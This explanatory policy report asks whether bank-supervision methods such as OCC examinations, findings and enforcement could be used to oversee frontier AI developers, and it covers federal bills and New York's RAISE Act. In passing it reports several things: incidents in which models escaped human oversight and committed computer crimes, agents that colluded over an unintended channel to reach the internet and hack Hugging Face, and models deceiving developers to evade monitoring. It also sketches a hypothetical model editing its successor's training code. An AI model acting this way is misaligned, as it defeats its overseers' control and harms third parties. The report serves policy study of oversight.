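# Can financial supervision methods be used to oversee frontier AI developers?

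## How financial supervision works, and what a frontier AI developer is

Financial supervision is the continuing oversight of banks, insurers and similar firms by officials who can see a firm's internal information and press for changes even when the firm has broken no rule. In the United States, according to the Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision*, three federal agencies supervise banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. State agencies also supervise some banks.

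Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. No American agency yet supervises them the way the OCC supervises national banks. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require the largest developers to send safety reports to the regulator that oversees the state's banks and insurers, and several proposals would go further.

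### Rules, supervision and enforcement

The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Reform* (2018) divides the government's work on banks into rulemaking, supervision and enforcement. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, the legal scholar Daniel Tarullo gives an example that helps distinguish the three, using credit lines, which are promises to lend a customer up to a set sum on request.

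The first international capital standards, which American agencies wrote into their own rules, required banks to hold capital against credit lines that ran for more than a year, but not against shorter ones. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. At the 8 percent minimum, $100 million in thirteen-month lines to companies required $4 million of capital. Lines of 364 days required none, so banks wrote many lines of just under a year. The banks obeyed this regulation, a written rule, but ended up with more risk than its drafters had counted on, because the drafters had presumably assumed an ordinary mix of shorter and longer terms.

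Regulators later put a charge on every committed credit line. Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer lines that are "uncommitted" on paper but come with an informal assurance that the money will be there. Banks do not formally report uncommitted lines, so an official has to be inside the bank to notice this. An examiner who found such assurances could ask how many there were and press the bank to treat those lines as committed. This would be supervision, because she would be using her judgment about a practice that no rule covers.

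Enforcement is the use of legal sanctions. If the same bank had booked plainly committed credit lines as uncommitted, it would have broken the capital rule, and its agency could have fined it and ordered it to stop.

Bank supervisors can object to risky practices that the rules allow, so the Federal Reserve's comparison of supervisors to referees fits the checking of rules better than it fits supervision. Most of what supervisors tell banks is not legally binding, as Tarullo notes, but they intend it to change what banks do, and it usually does. Tarullo thinks that where a rule exists, supervisors should stop banks from undermining it but should not privately pressure them to meet a stricter requirement than the rule sets.

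### Why governments supervise banks

Few other industries have officials who object to lawful conduct. Banking has them partly because outsiders cannot see how risky a bank's assets are. A balance sheet shows investors what share of the assets is commercial property loans, but not how carefully the bank checked the borrowers or what the buildings would sell for today. Borrowers can keep up payments on a bad loan for years until a downturn exposes the problem. A bank can also move money into a new kind of lending much faster than a factory can retool, so its risk can grow quickly without outsiders noticing.

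Deposit insurance gives insured depositors little reason to monitor what a bank does with their money, because they get it back if the bank fails. The bank can therefore fund excessive risks cheaply, a problem economists call moral hazard. A bank's failure also harms many people besides its shareholders. Creditors go unpaid, depositors run from other banks that look similar, and sound businesses cannot borrow.

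Tarullo adds that an environmental agency can measure a chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit, but nobody can observe a bank's probability of failure. A rule that capped it at, say, 1 percent would therefore be impossible to check. Regulators instead limit things they can observe, such as capital and ready cash, as stand-ins for the risk. They then need people inside the bank to see where the stand-ins no longer reflect the risk.

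### One examination, step by step

Suppose a mid-sized national bank has lent heavily against office buildings. The OCC will fully examine the bank on site once every "supervisory cycle", generally every 12 to 18 months, according to its *Examinations*. The OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), the central handbook for its examiners, gives the sequence of steps.

Planning starts long before anyone visits. The examiner-in-charge, who leads the work on that bank, keeps a written strategy that covers three cycles and lists the objective and staff days for each planned activity. Before the visit, she reads the bank's supervisory history and its customers' complaints, talks to management about what has changed, and sends a letter requesting documents. She then writes a memo that divides the work among her team. In this case, she would assign experienced credit examiners to the office loans.

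The visit opens with an entrance meeting, where the examiner-in-charge explains the scope and settles which of the bank's staff will be available. To check that the bank's controls work in practice as well as on paper, her team pulls loan files, questions managers and internal auditors, and samples transactions, even in areas that look safe. If doubts remain about the bank's audits or controls, the team can move to more intensive checks. The examiners share preliminary findings as they go, and the bankers can respond with more information. At an exit meeting, the examiner-in-charge presents conclusions and provisional ratings, and asks management to commit to fixing any problems.

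The most important product of this work is the supervisory finding, a written criticism that management must address. US bank agencies commonly call it a "matter requiring attention". Under the OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the manual in force since August, each finding deals with one concern and has five parts. A finding on the office loans might read as follows. The concern is that the bank still values the buildings on appraisals made before tenants left. The cause is that no manager is responsible for ordering new appraisals. The consequence is a series of losses large enough to reduce the bank's capital. The corrective action is to reappraise the buildings and set money aside for the likely losses. The commitment is management's promise to do so, with a date and the name of the person responsible. The finding also records whether the bank discovered the problem itself,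 which would count in its favor.

Examiners can raise a weakness that falls short of the standard for a finding as a "supervisory observation", which the bank may ignore. They cannot ask for a plan or track the bank's response, and they cannot turn the observation into a finding merely because the bank did nothing.

The board of directors receives a report of examination at least once a cycle, and the examiner-in-charge meets the directors after they have read it. Management writes an action plan, which should address root causes and set deadlines and benchmarks, and the directors must hold management to it. The examiners follow up later, and close a finding only when they have established that the bank fixed the problem and that the fix works. If the same problem returns within three years, they mark it as a repeat.

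*Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026) describes how the OCC can escalate if the bank does not fix the problem in time. The usual next step is a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that the OCC typically does not make public. A cease-and-desist order is more severe. It is generally public, and a federal court can enforce it. If the bank's board agrees to the order, it is called a consent order. Violating the order can lead to financial penalties, and violating it willfully is a ground for receivership, in which the government takes over the bank. OCC policy is to use the least intervention that will reasonably fix the problem, and to escalate faster with large or complex banks. The OCC can also skip steps.

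The grounds on which examiners may issue a finding narrowed this year. Under the OCC's 2018 handbook, a practice that departed from sound governance, internal control or risk management could be enough. Under a joint OCC and FDIC rule (Federal Register, 2026) that took effect on November 2, a finding requires either an imprudent practice or a violation of banking law. The practice must be imprudent by generally accepted standards, and it must have materially harmed the bank's finances, or be reasonably expected to harm them or to threaten the deposit insurance fund. For violations of law, the OCC issues findings only when the violation is substantive. Severe cybersecurity weaknesses can still qualify, but only on the basis of the financial damage they could do.

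Opponents of the rule argued that it would keep examiners from catching risks early, and that sloppy policies and procedures are often the first sign of financial trouble. The OCC and FDIC answered that this did not match their experience. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). Anyone who wants bank-style supervision for AI companies therefore has to say whether they mean supervision under the new rule or the older approach, which let examiners demand that a bank fix a weak control before anyone could show what harm it might cause.

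### Ratings, secrecy, levies and resident teams

Examiners also grade the bank under a system called CAMELS, named after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it) and sensitivity to market risk. They mark each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A bank with a poor mark pays more for deposit insurance and may need permission to change its directors or senior managers. According to Tarullo, a 1999 law allows a bank to share an owner with an investment bank only if its overall mark is 1 or 2.

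The CAMELS rating system dates from 1979, and the council of financial agencies that wrote it, the FFIEC, has been revising it. When the agencies analyzed their ratings from 2000 to 2025, they found that the management mark had the most influence on the overall mark, particularly in recent years. The council's May proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would end the "special consideration" that examiners now give to management, and would generally reserve a management mark of 3 or worse for weaknesses that create material financial risk. The FFIEC (2026) announced that the council had settled its final text on December 4, with the same emphasis on financial condition. Each agency still has to adopt it. The OCC's examiners will use the old system until the OCC adopts the new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

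The bank's customers learn almost nothing about this. Examination reports and supervisory letters are confidential, and a bank may generally disclose them only with the OCC's prior approval. The OCC argues in *Bank Supervision* (2026) that effective supervision depends on candid exchanges, which publicity would discourage. In August it proposed to loosen the rule somewhat, by widening the exceptions for sharing and by releasing some older material. Secrecy makes supervision hard for outsiders to judge, since the public usually sees how a bank was supervised only after it has failed, as happened with three large banks in the spring of 2023.

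The OCC assigns examiners to work full time on each of the largest and most complex banks, rather than only visiting periodically. A team led by an examiner-in-charge assesses the bank's risks throughout the year. The OCC's *Large Bank Supervision* (2018) provides for rotating the examiners-in-charge from time to time, partly to keep them objective.

The OCC funds all of its supervision through assessments, the statutory term for levies on the banks it oversees. The *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure* lists a bank's activities and assets among the factors the agency may consider in setting them. In September 2025, the OCC cut its general rates by 30 percent on a bank's assets up to $40 billion and by 22 percent on assets above that. It then kept the lower rates for 2026 (OCC, 2025).

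### How the remedies grew

Examiners had influence over banks long before they had moderate legal tools. When Congress created the OCC's system of national banks in 1863, the agency's main sanction against a bank that broke the law was to close it. Closing a bank over a small breach was drastic and could deprive the town of its source of credit, so the OCC often held back. Examiners could demand changes at a bank that was merely imprudent, but they could enforce the demand only if the bank had also broken the statute and the Comptroller was willing to close it. The FDIC, which dates from the 1930s, began in a similar position, with little power beyond withdrawing a bank's deposit insurance.

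Congress later gave the agencies intermediate powers. In 1966 it let them issue cease-and-desist orders against "unsafe or unsound" practices and remove bank officials, and in 1978 it added civil money penalties. Tarullo also points out that banks need approval for mergers and new branches, so a bank with a merger pending may respond more diligently to its examiners' complaints.

### What a frontier developer does

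A frontier AI developer's central activity is the training run. Engineers pass enormous quantities of text, code and images through a neural network, and a program adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the material well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, use software tools and carry out long tasks. The company tests the model for dangerous abilities, then sells access to it or, in some cases, publishes the weights for anyone to download. Its staff often use a model before the public can, including for research on the next one, so some of the risk arises before there is a product to inspect.

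The laws identify these companies by the size of the training run. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That many operations would take about two months on 20,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds.

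A large developer under the California law must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is capable enough to be dangerous, what protections it then applies, and how it reviews those protections before release or extensive internal use. It must also cover how the company uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights from theft, responds to safety incidents, and makes sure staff follow the framework. For instance, a company might write that once a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, it will release the model only with filters that block such requests and with tighter security around the weights.

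In California, "catastrophic" refers to a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

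Nobody can observe the probability that a model will help cause such an incident, so a framework relies on tests of what the model can do, much as bank rules rely on capital. Bank examiners would be less familiar with the harm, which falls on third parties and may never appear in the developer's accounts. They can now write most findings only by citing damage to the bank's finances or to the insurance fund.

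Four methods from finance could be used on these companies. Continuous supervision would have officials follow one developer all year and see its internal information. An examination would be a structured review of the developer's records, systems and staff, ending in findings it must answer. Certification would require the developer's leaders to sign a yearly statement that it complied with a rule, as New York's financial firms already do under the state's cybersecurity regulation, Part 500. Sanctions would range from consent orders and fines to an order to stop.

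## The case for government examiners inside AI companies

People who want government examiners inside AI companies start from how little the government knows. Experts disagree about which dangers are serious, the technology changes within months, and the companies hold most of the evidence. A legislature that writes detailed rules now could easily get them wrong, but if it waits, it may learn of a danger only after the damage is done. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes supervision as a way to avoid both problems. Officials would get access to the companies now and decide what to demand as they learned more.

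### Information and discretion

Wills defines supervision as the power to gather information combined with discretion over how to respond to it. Officials can read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at any level without first opening an investigation. They can then choose to give informal advice, require a change, delay a product or begin enforcement. They need this discretion to deal with dangers that no rule anticipated, and they need the information to avoid guessing.

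Wills expects the combination to suit AI because supervisors can change what they look for without waiting for a new regulation. Companies also have a reason to volunteer information, since doing so may lead to lighter treatment. Many of the gravest risks were still speculative when Wills wrote, so it made sense to watch for them before restricting anyone. Governments already supervise industries that understand their own technology better than officials do, including aviation and nuclear power.

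Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* reserves supervision for cases that meet three conditions: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills argues that frontier AI qualifies because no other approach can reduce the risks without stifling innovation. The third condition is the hardest to establish in advance, since it depends on whether the government can hire capable examiners and whether those examiners would find anything they could measure. Wills concedes that supervisors may act arbitrarily or grow too deferential to the industry, but thinks careful design can limit these problems.

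A statute would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Similarly, nobody may run a national bank without a charter from the OCC. Supervised developers would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors could follow up on anything that worried them.

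At first, supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's license. Wills would also let supervisors time releases so that important institutions could prepare. For example, they might hold back a model unusually good at finding software flaws until hospitals and power companies had patched their systems.

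Wills describes a bank supervisor as someone who can require changes after spotting a worrying pattern. That is closer to the OCC's approach before November's rule than to its current one, so Congress would have to grant the wider discretion explicitly.

### Continuous attention to one company

Some supporters want a more intensive form, which they call dedicated continuous supervision. They think it matters most that officials can see nearly everything, watch all the time, and know one company very well. People usually picture the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who keep offices at power plants, but these supporters consider the office the least important part.

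In continuous supervision, examiners combine routine monitoring with occasional deep reviews of single topics. For the routine part, large banks send their supervisors reports at intervals from daily to quarterly, and bank staff from the directors down meet examiners regularly. Some of this monitoring can be automated. Computers at FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American securities brokers, scan trading reports for signs of manipulation, and a supervisor of AI developers could take a similar feed from a developer's own monitoring systems. This works only for data in a standard form, so examiners would still have to ask managers how they became comfortable with their decisions.

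A dedicated team works on one company and stays long enough to understand it. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such a team learns how the company's systems fit together and whom to ask about them, and employees may informally tell it things that would never appear in a written report. But a team that works on one company can miss risks that arise between companies, so after the 2008 financial crisis supervisors began to examine the same topic at many banks at once.

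None of this requires examiners to have a permanent desk at the developer. British bank supervisors, unlike the OCC's resident teams, mostly work from their own offices. AI examiners could also do most of their work remotely because most of what they need is electronic, whereas a nuclear inspector needs to walk around the plant. The main exception is close examination of a model's weights, which examiners should probably do on the developer's premises so that the agency does not hold a copy that somebody could steal.

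One argument for supervising a single company so closely is that it makes evasion harder. A company that knows exactly what it must report can make the report look good without reducing the risk, as banks did when they wrote 364-day credit lines. It is harder to prepare for an examiner who may ask about anything. Close supervision can also catch problems sooner. AI companies concentrate their safety tests around the release of a new model, and an annual visit could miss a dangerous period of internal use entirely.

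This would be expensive, and justified only for a small industry with very high stakes. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants and far fewer frontier AI developers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) counts roughly five, and suggests that with so few, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new private assessment industry could. The paper also warns about evaluations that cannot block a release and that lapse if the agency misses a deadline. The strength of such a check depends on the agency's capacity to finish on time.

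Governments supervise banks and nuclear plants intensively, but that does not show that intensive supervision works. They could have adopted it because disasters frightened the public. The comparison therefore gives limited support for placing examiners inside AI companies.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

A law of this kind has to define whom it covers. Wills gives the computing power used to train a model as an example of a trigger for coverage. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that such triggers become less suitable over time, and that the law should define its coverage by company instead.

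The main example in the case for government examiners is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, a model whose improvement came in large part from spending longer on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

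Even counting the operations is hard. If a company uses one model to generate training material for another, it is unclear whether the computing for the first should count toward the second. It is also unclear how to treat a successor that stays under the threshold by using a more efficient design that a covered model produced. Lawmakers could settle these questions, but companies could try to engineer around each answer. A trigger based on dangerous behavior would be worse in one respect, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for the behavior.

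Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a company's spending to decide whether it is covered. Their sample text applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current one, though the figure is only an illustration. A company's budget changes more slowly than its models do, and a legislator without technical training can understand it. California and New York have since combined a computing threshold with a revenue threshold. A company that spent $2 billion on this research but earned only $400 million would be covered by the sample text but not by the heavier state duties.

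The more important part of the argument is about what officials should examine once the law applies. Some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire somebody who sabotages its security. It might also combine a highly capable model that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology with a weak model that has it, and officials who tested each model separately could pass both.

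Banking law already focuses largely on the company rather than on individual products. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, and a pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. A financial product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's internal processes fail, so regulators oversee the whole bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is closer to banking. But they do not say how strict the requirements should be, and a spending threshold would work equally well for a simple disclosure law or a team of examiners.

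### From principles to rules

Examiners also need a standard to judge a company against. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares principles, such as that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, with rules, such as that developers must test for dangerous capabilities by following a named protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and make it clear what companies must do, but they can go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer but leave open what a company has to do.

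They advise starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently building up the government's expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time, with examiners supplying much of the evidence for the changes. For example, the law might at first require only adequate testing, and examiners might find that one developer tests its models with software tools while four others don't. If the tools reveal dangerous abilities that the other tests miss, the regulator would have good grounds to require everyone to use them.

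Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind this advice, and say that a reader who rejects them might prefer more rules from the start. They assume that the risks are changing and poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices, though their incentives differ from the public's. They also assume that developers can live with some legal uncertainty. Finally, they assume that regulators have limited expertise, but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. These last two assumptions are in tension. The second is plausible, since it is often easier to criticize a plan than to write one, but an examiner who knows too little will struggle to do either.

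In September 2026, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate about that summer's incidents, in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes. The coalition asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. The incidents strengthen the case for access. They also weaken one of Wills's reasons for holding off on firm rules, which was that the worst risks were speculative.

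### The federal bills

Three proposals in Congress now include parts of this program. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank examination. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them to the public or to their own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.

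The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make a company set and keep to limits on how quickly its models' capabilities grow. CAISI could require a minimum of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, by which time the companies could be several model generations further on.

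Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three proposals. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments, and she promised civil penalties for violations. Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

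In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, by Senator Adam Schiff (2026), praised the idea of independent monitors within AI companies and called for a law requiring them everywhere. On December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff announced the MONITOR Act, which would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the testing, so the government would make the final decision without placing its own testers inside the companies.

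The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version earlier in 2026. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to independent audits, according to *What They're Saying*, a summary from Trahan's office. A supporter quoted by Obernolte's office praised the bill for tying its coverage to a company's spending on AI research, the kind of trigger Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. Trahan's revised version also uses independent organizations, and it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not signed on to it, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

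None of these proposals is law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress.

### An example: an unreleased model in heavy use

Suppose Wills's design is in force and a developer reports each month how it uses its chips. The share of its computing used to run an unreleased model for its own staff rose from 5 percent in March to 30 percent in May. The company has announced nothing and, as far as its supervisor knows, has broken no rule.

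In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI would threaten everyone, criticizes an earlier Senate bill for not requiring developers to disclose a model before training begins or before staff start to use it. Without a duty to report, officials might never notice the model.

The examiners would start with the company's own decisions about using a model internally. They would ask who approved that use, which tests the approval was based on, what the model can do without a person's permission, and who reads the logs. They would then compare the answers with the company's commitments on internal use in its published safety framework.

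Suppose examiners learn that the model now designs and runs experiments for its successor, and can edit the successor's training code. The safety team last tested the model in February, and the company has trained it further since. An automated monitor flags suspicious sessions, but one engineer reviews all the flags and is three weeks behind.

At this point the examiners would want evidence of their own. They could have the February tests repeated on the current version of the model and on a copy that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, because refusals can hide what a model can do. They could also read a sample of the model's logs, including the reasoning it writes before it acts. They probably wouldn't examine the training algorithms, since these are commercially sensitive and the examiners would learn little about the danger from them.

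Examiners would also look beyond the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a model with hidden bad aims could spread its faults to everything it works on if it helps build new models or monitor a company's security. Whether that could happen at a given company depends largely on who checks the model's changes to the code.

The supervisor might first mention that another developer, which it would not name, has a second engineer approve every such change. If the company did nothing, the supervisor could then issue a written finding in the OCC's format. The concern would be that the model can alter its successor's training without review, the cause that the company's safety checks apply mainly at release, and the consequence that a hidden fault could pass into the next model. The company would then have to name a person responsible for the repair and set a deadline.

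If the examiners thought the danger was more urgent, they could require the company to cut off the model's access to the training code until the new tests were complete. They could also delay the successor's release. Revoking the license would stop the company's main business, so a supervisor might hesitate to do it, as the early OCC hesitated to close banks. The supervisor would therefore influence the company mostly through the milder steps.

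Under the SAFE AI draft, the government's evaluators would have tested the model before the staff began to use it, and CAISI could have set a minimum level of human oversight for its research. A separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how AI systems develop later models, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. This would help the examiners judge whether the jump from 5 to 30 percent was unusual. A law that required approval only before public release would give officials no authority over this model until the company decided to sell it.

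## The case for New York's approach: reports to a financial regulator

New York has already enacted a law more modest than the bills in Congress. The RAISE Act will require frontier developers to publish certain documents and report certain events to the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), but it does not let DFS examine developers as it examines banks and insurers. Supporters think that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed safety rules, and that public commitments and regular reports are worth having in the meantime.

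### From the 2025 bill to the final law

DFS's role was added after state lawmakers passed the first version on June 12, 2025. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, that version would have left enforcement to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores described a company that spends six months on safety tests and loses customers to a rival that spends three, so the next time it also spends three. Bores thought New York had already solved this problem in cybersecurity by setting minimum standards for every competitor. One model was Part 500, the 2017 regulation for financial firms, and another was a 2019 law covering any business that holds New Yorkers' data. Companies had to run a security program, document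 it and report breaches, and Wall Street firms stayed in New York under these rules.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on the condition that the legislature amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* quotes her complaint that the draft imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments replaced the act's text and put a new office within DFS in charge of it.

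Hochul and the sponsors gave fuller reasons for wanting a dedicated office than for making it part of DFS. Her staff said the office was meant to ensure transparency about frontier models, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The sponsors emphasized in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that developers would pay for the office and that it could issue regulations. In January Hochul proposed a wider role for it as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). It would also coordinate the state's policies on social media, chatbots and pricing algorithms, according to JD Supra's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda*.

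The most practical reason for choosing DFS is that it already has staff with relevant expertise. In September, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported that DFS employees with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law. DFS has also enforced Part 500 for almost a decade, so it has experience receiving sensitive reports from companies and pursuing those that break a technical rule. States could also exchange confidential AI reports over a platform that financial regulators already use, as Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*.

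### Why the law resembles California's

The amendments brought the act close to SB 53, which California had enacted a few months earlier. Hochul wanted the two states to set a common benchmark for the industry. She also had a political reason to avoid a conflict between them, because a week before she signed the bill, President Trump had issued an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, quotes a White House official who objected to "a patchwork of conflicting state laws". That objection applies less to two laws that match, and the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment for much the same reason.

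The two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so a developer can write one set of documents for both states. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's 15 days, and raises the maximum fine for repeat violations to $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that DFS also has broad rulemaking power that its California counterpart lacks.

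New York gave up some outside checks on developers. The version Hochul signed in December required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and to make unredacted copies of their safety protocols available to state officials, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The bill Bores defended would also have stopped a company from releasing a model that it had found unreasonably dangerous in its own tests. The final law contains none of these provisions. Illinois, by contrast, will require independent audits from 2028.

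### What developers must publish and report

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as enacted, occupies sections 1420 to 1429 of the state's General Business Law. Section 1421 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, as California does. They must review the framework every year, and if they make a material change, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Each developer therefore decides what counts as a dangerous capability and what to do about it, and is then legally bound by those decisions.

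A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every developer must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redactions, but must keep the redacted information for five years. Section 1421 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

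Section 1422 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. A developer must report an incident without harm only when a model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, and the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

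An incident from July 2026 shows how much could depend on that wording. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model. Narayan recounts that the agents found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the act had been in force and nobody had been hurt, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the agents had deceived it and whether their conduct showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. If it reasonably concluded that they had merely exploited a poorly isolated test environment, it might not have had to report the incident.

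Large developers must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another schedule DIGIT agrees to. This is the only regular report the act requires on models that the public cannot yet use. Narayan notes that companies sometimes run these models with fewer safeguards than their public ones.

The summaries and incident reports are exempt from New York's freedom of information law, but DIGIT may share them with other government bodies, including the attorney general. Beginning in January 2028, DIGIT will publish an annual report that gives anonymized information about incidents and recommends any changes to the law.

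### Registration, levies and penalties

Under Section 1428 (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of DIGIT's costs. The statement lists the developer's offices, its main owners and three people for officials to contact. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

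Registration resembles a license, but the act sets out no grounds on which DIGIT could refuse or revoke it. An AI developer only has to file a complete, truthful form and pay the levy, whereas someone who wants to open a national bank has to persuade the OCC that the bank deserves a charter. The levy covers all of DIGIT's costs of administering the act, in "pro rata shares", but the act does not specify whether a company's share depends on its revenue, its use of computing power or something else.

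DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT does not yet appear to have proposed any regulations under the RAISE Act.

DIGIT can penalize companies only over registration and the levy. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a company $1,000 for each day that its disclosure statement is missing or false, and collect any unpaid levy. The attorney general enforces the rest of the act and can sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. A court can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but these larger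 penalties do not apply to them. The act gives neither office the power to halt a model or order a repair.

On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, draft policy proposals and lend its expertise to other investigations, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit will also help enforce state laws on chatbots and on intimate images made with AI. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will head it.

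### How the act compares with bank supervision and Part 500

| | National bank supervision | Part 500 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | A bank needs a charter from the OCC | Covers firms that already need a license or similar authorization from DFS | No license, but large developers must file a disclosure statement |
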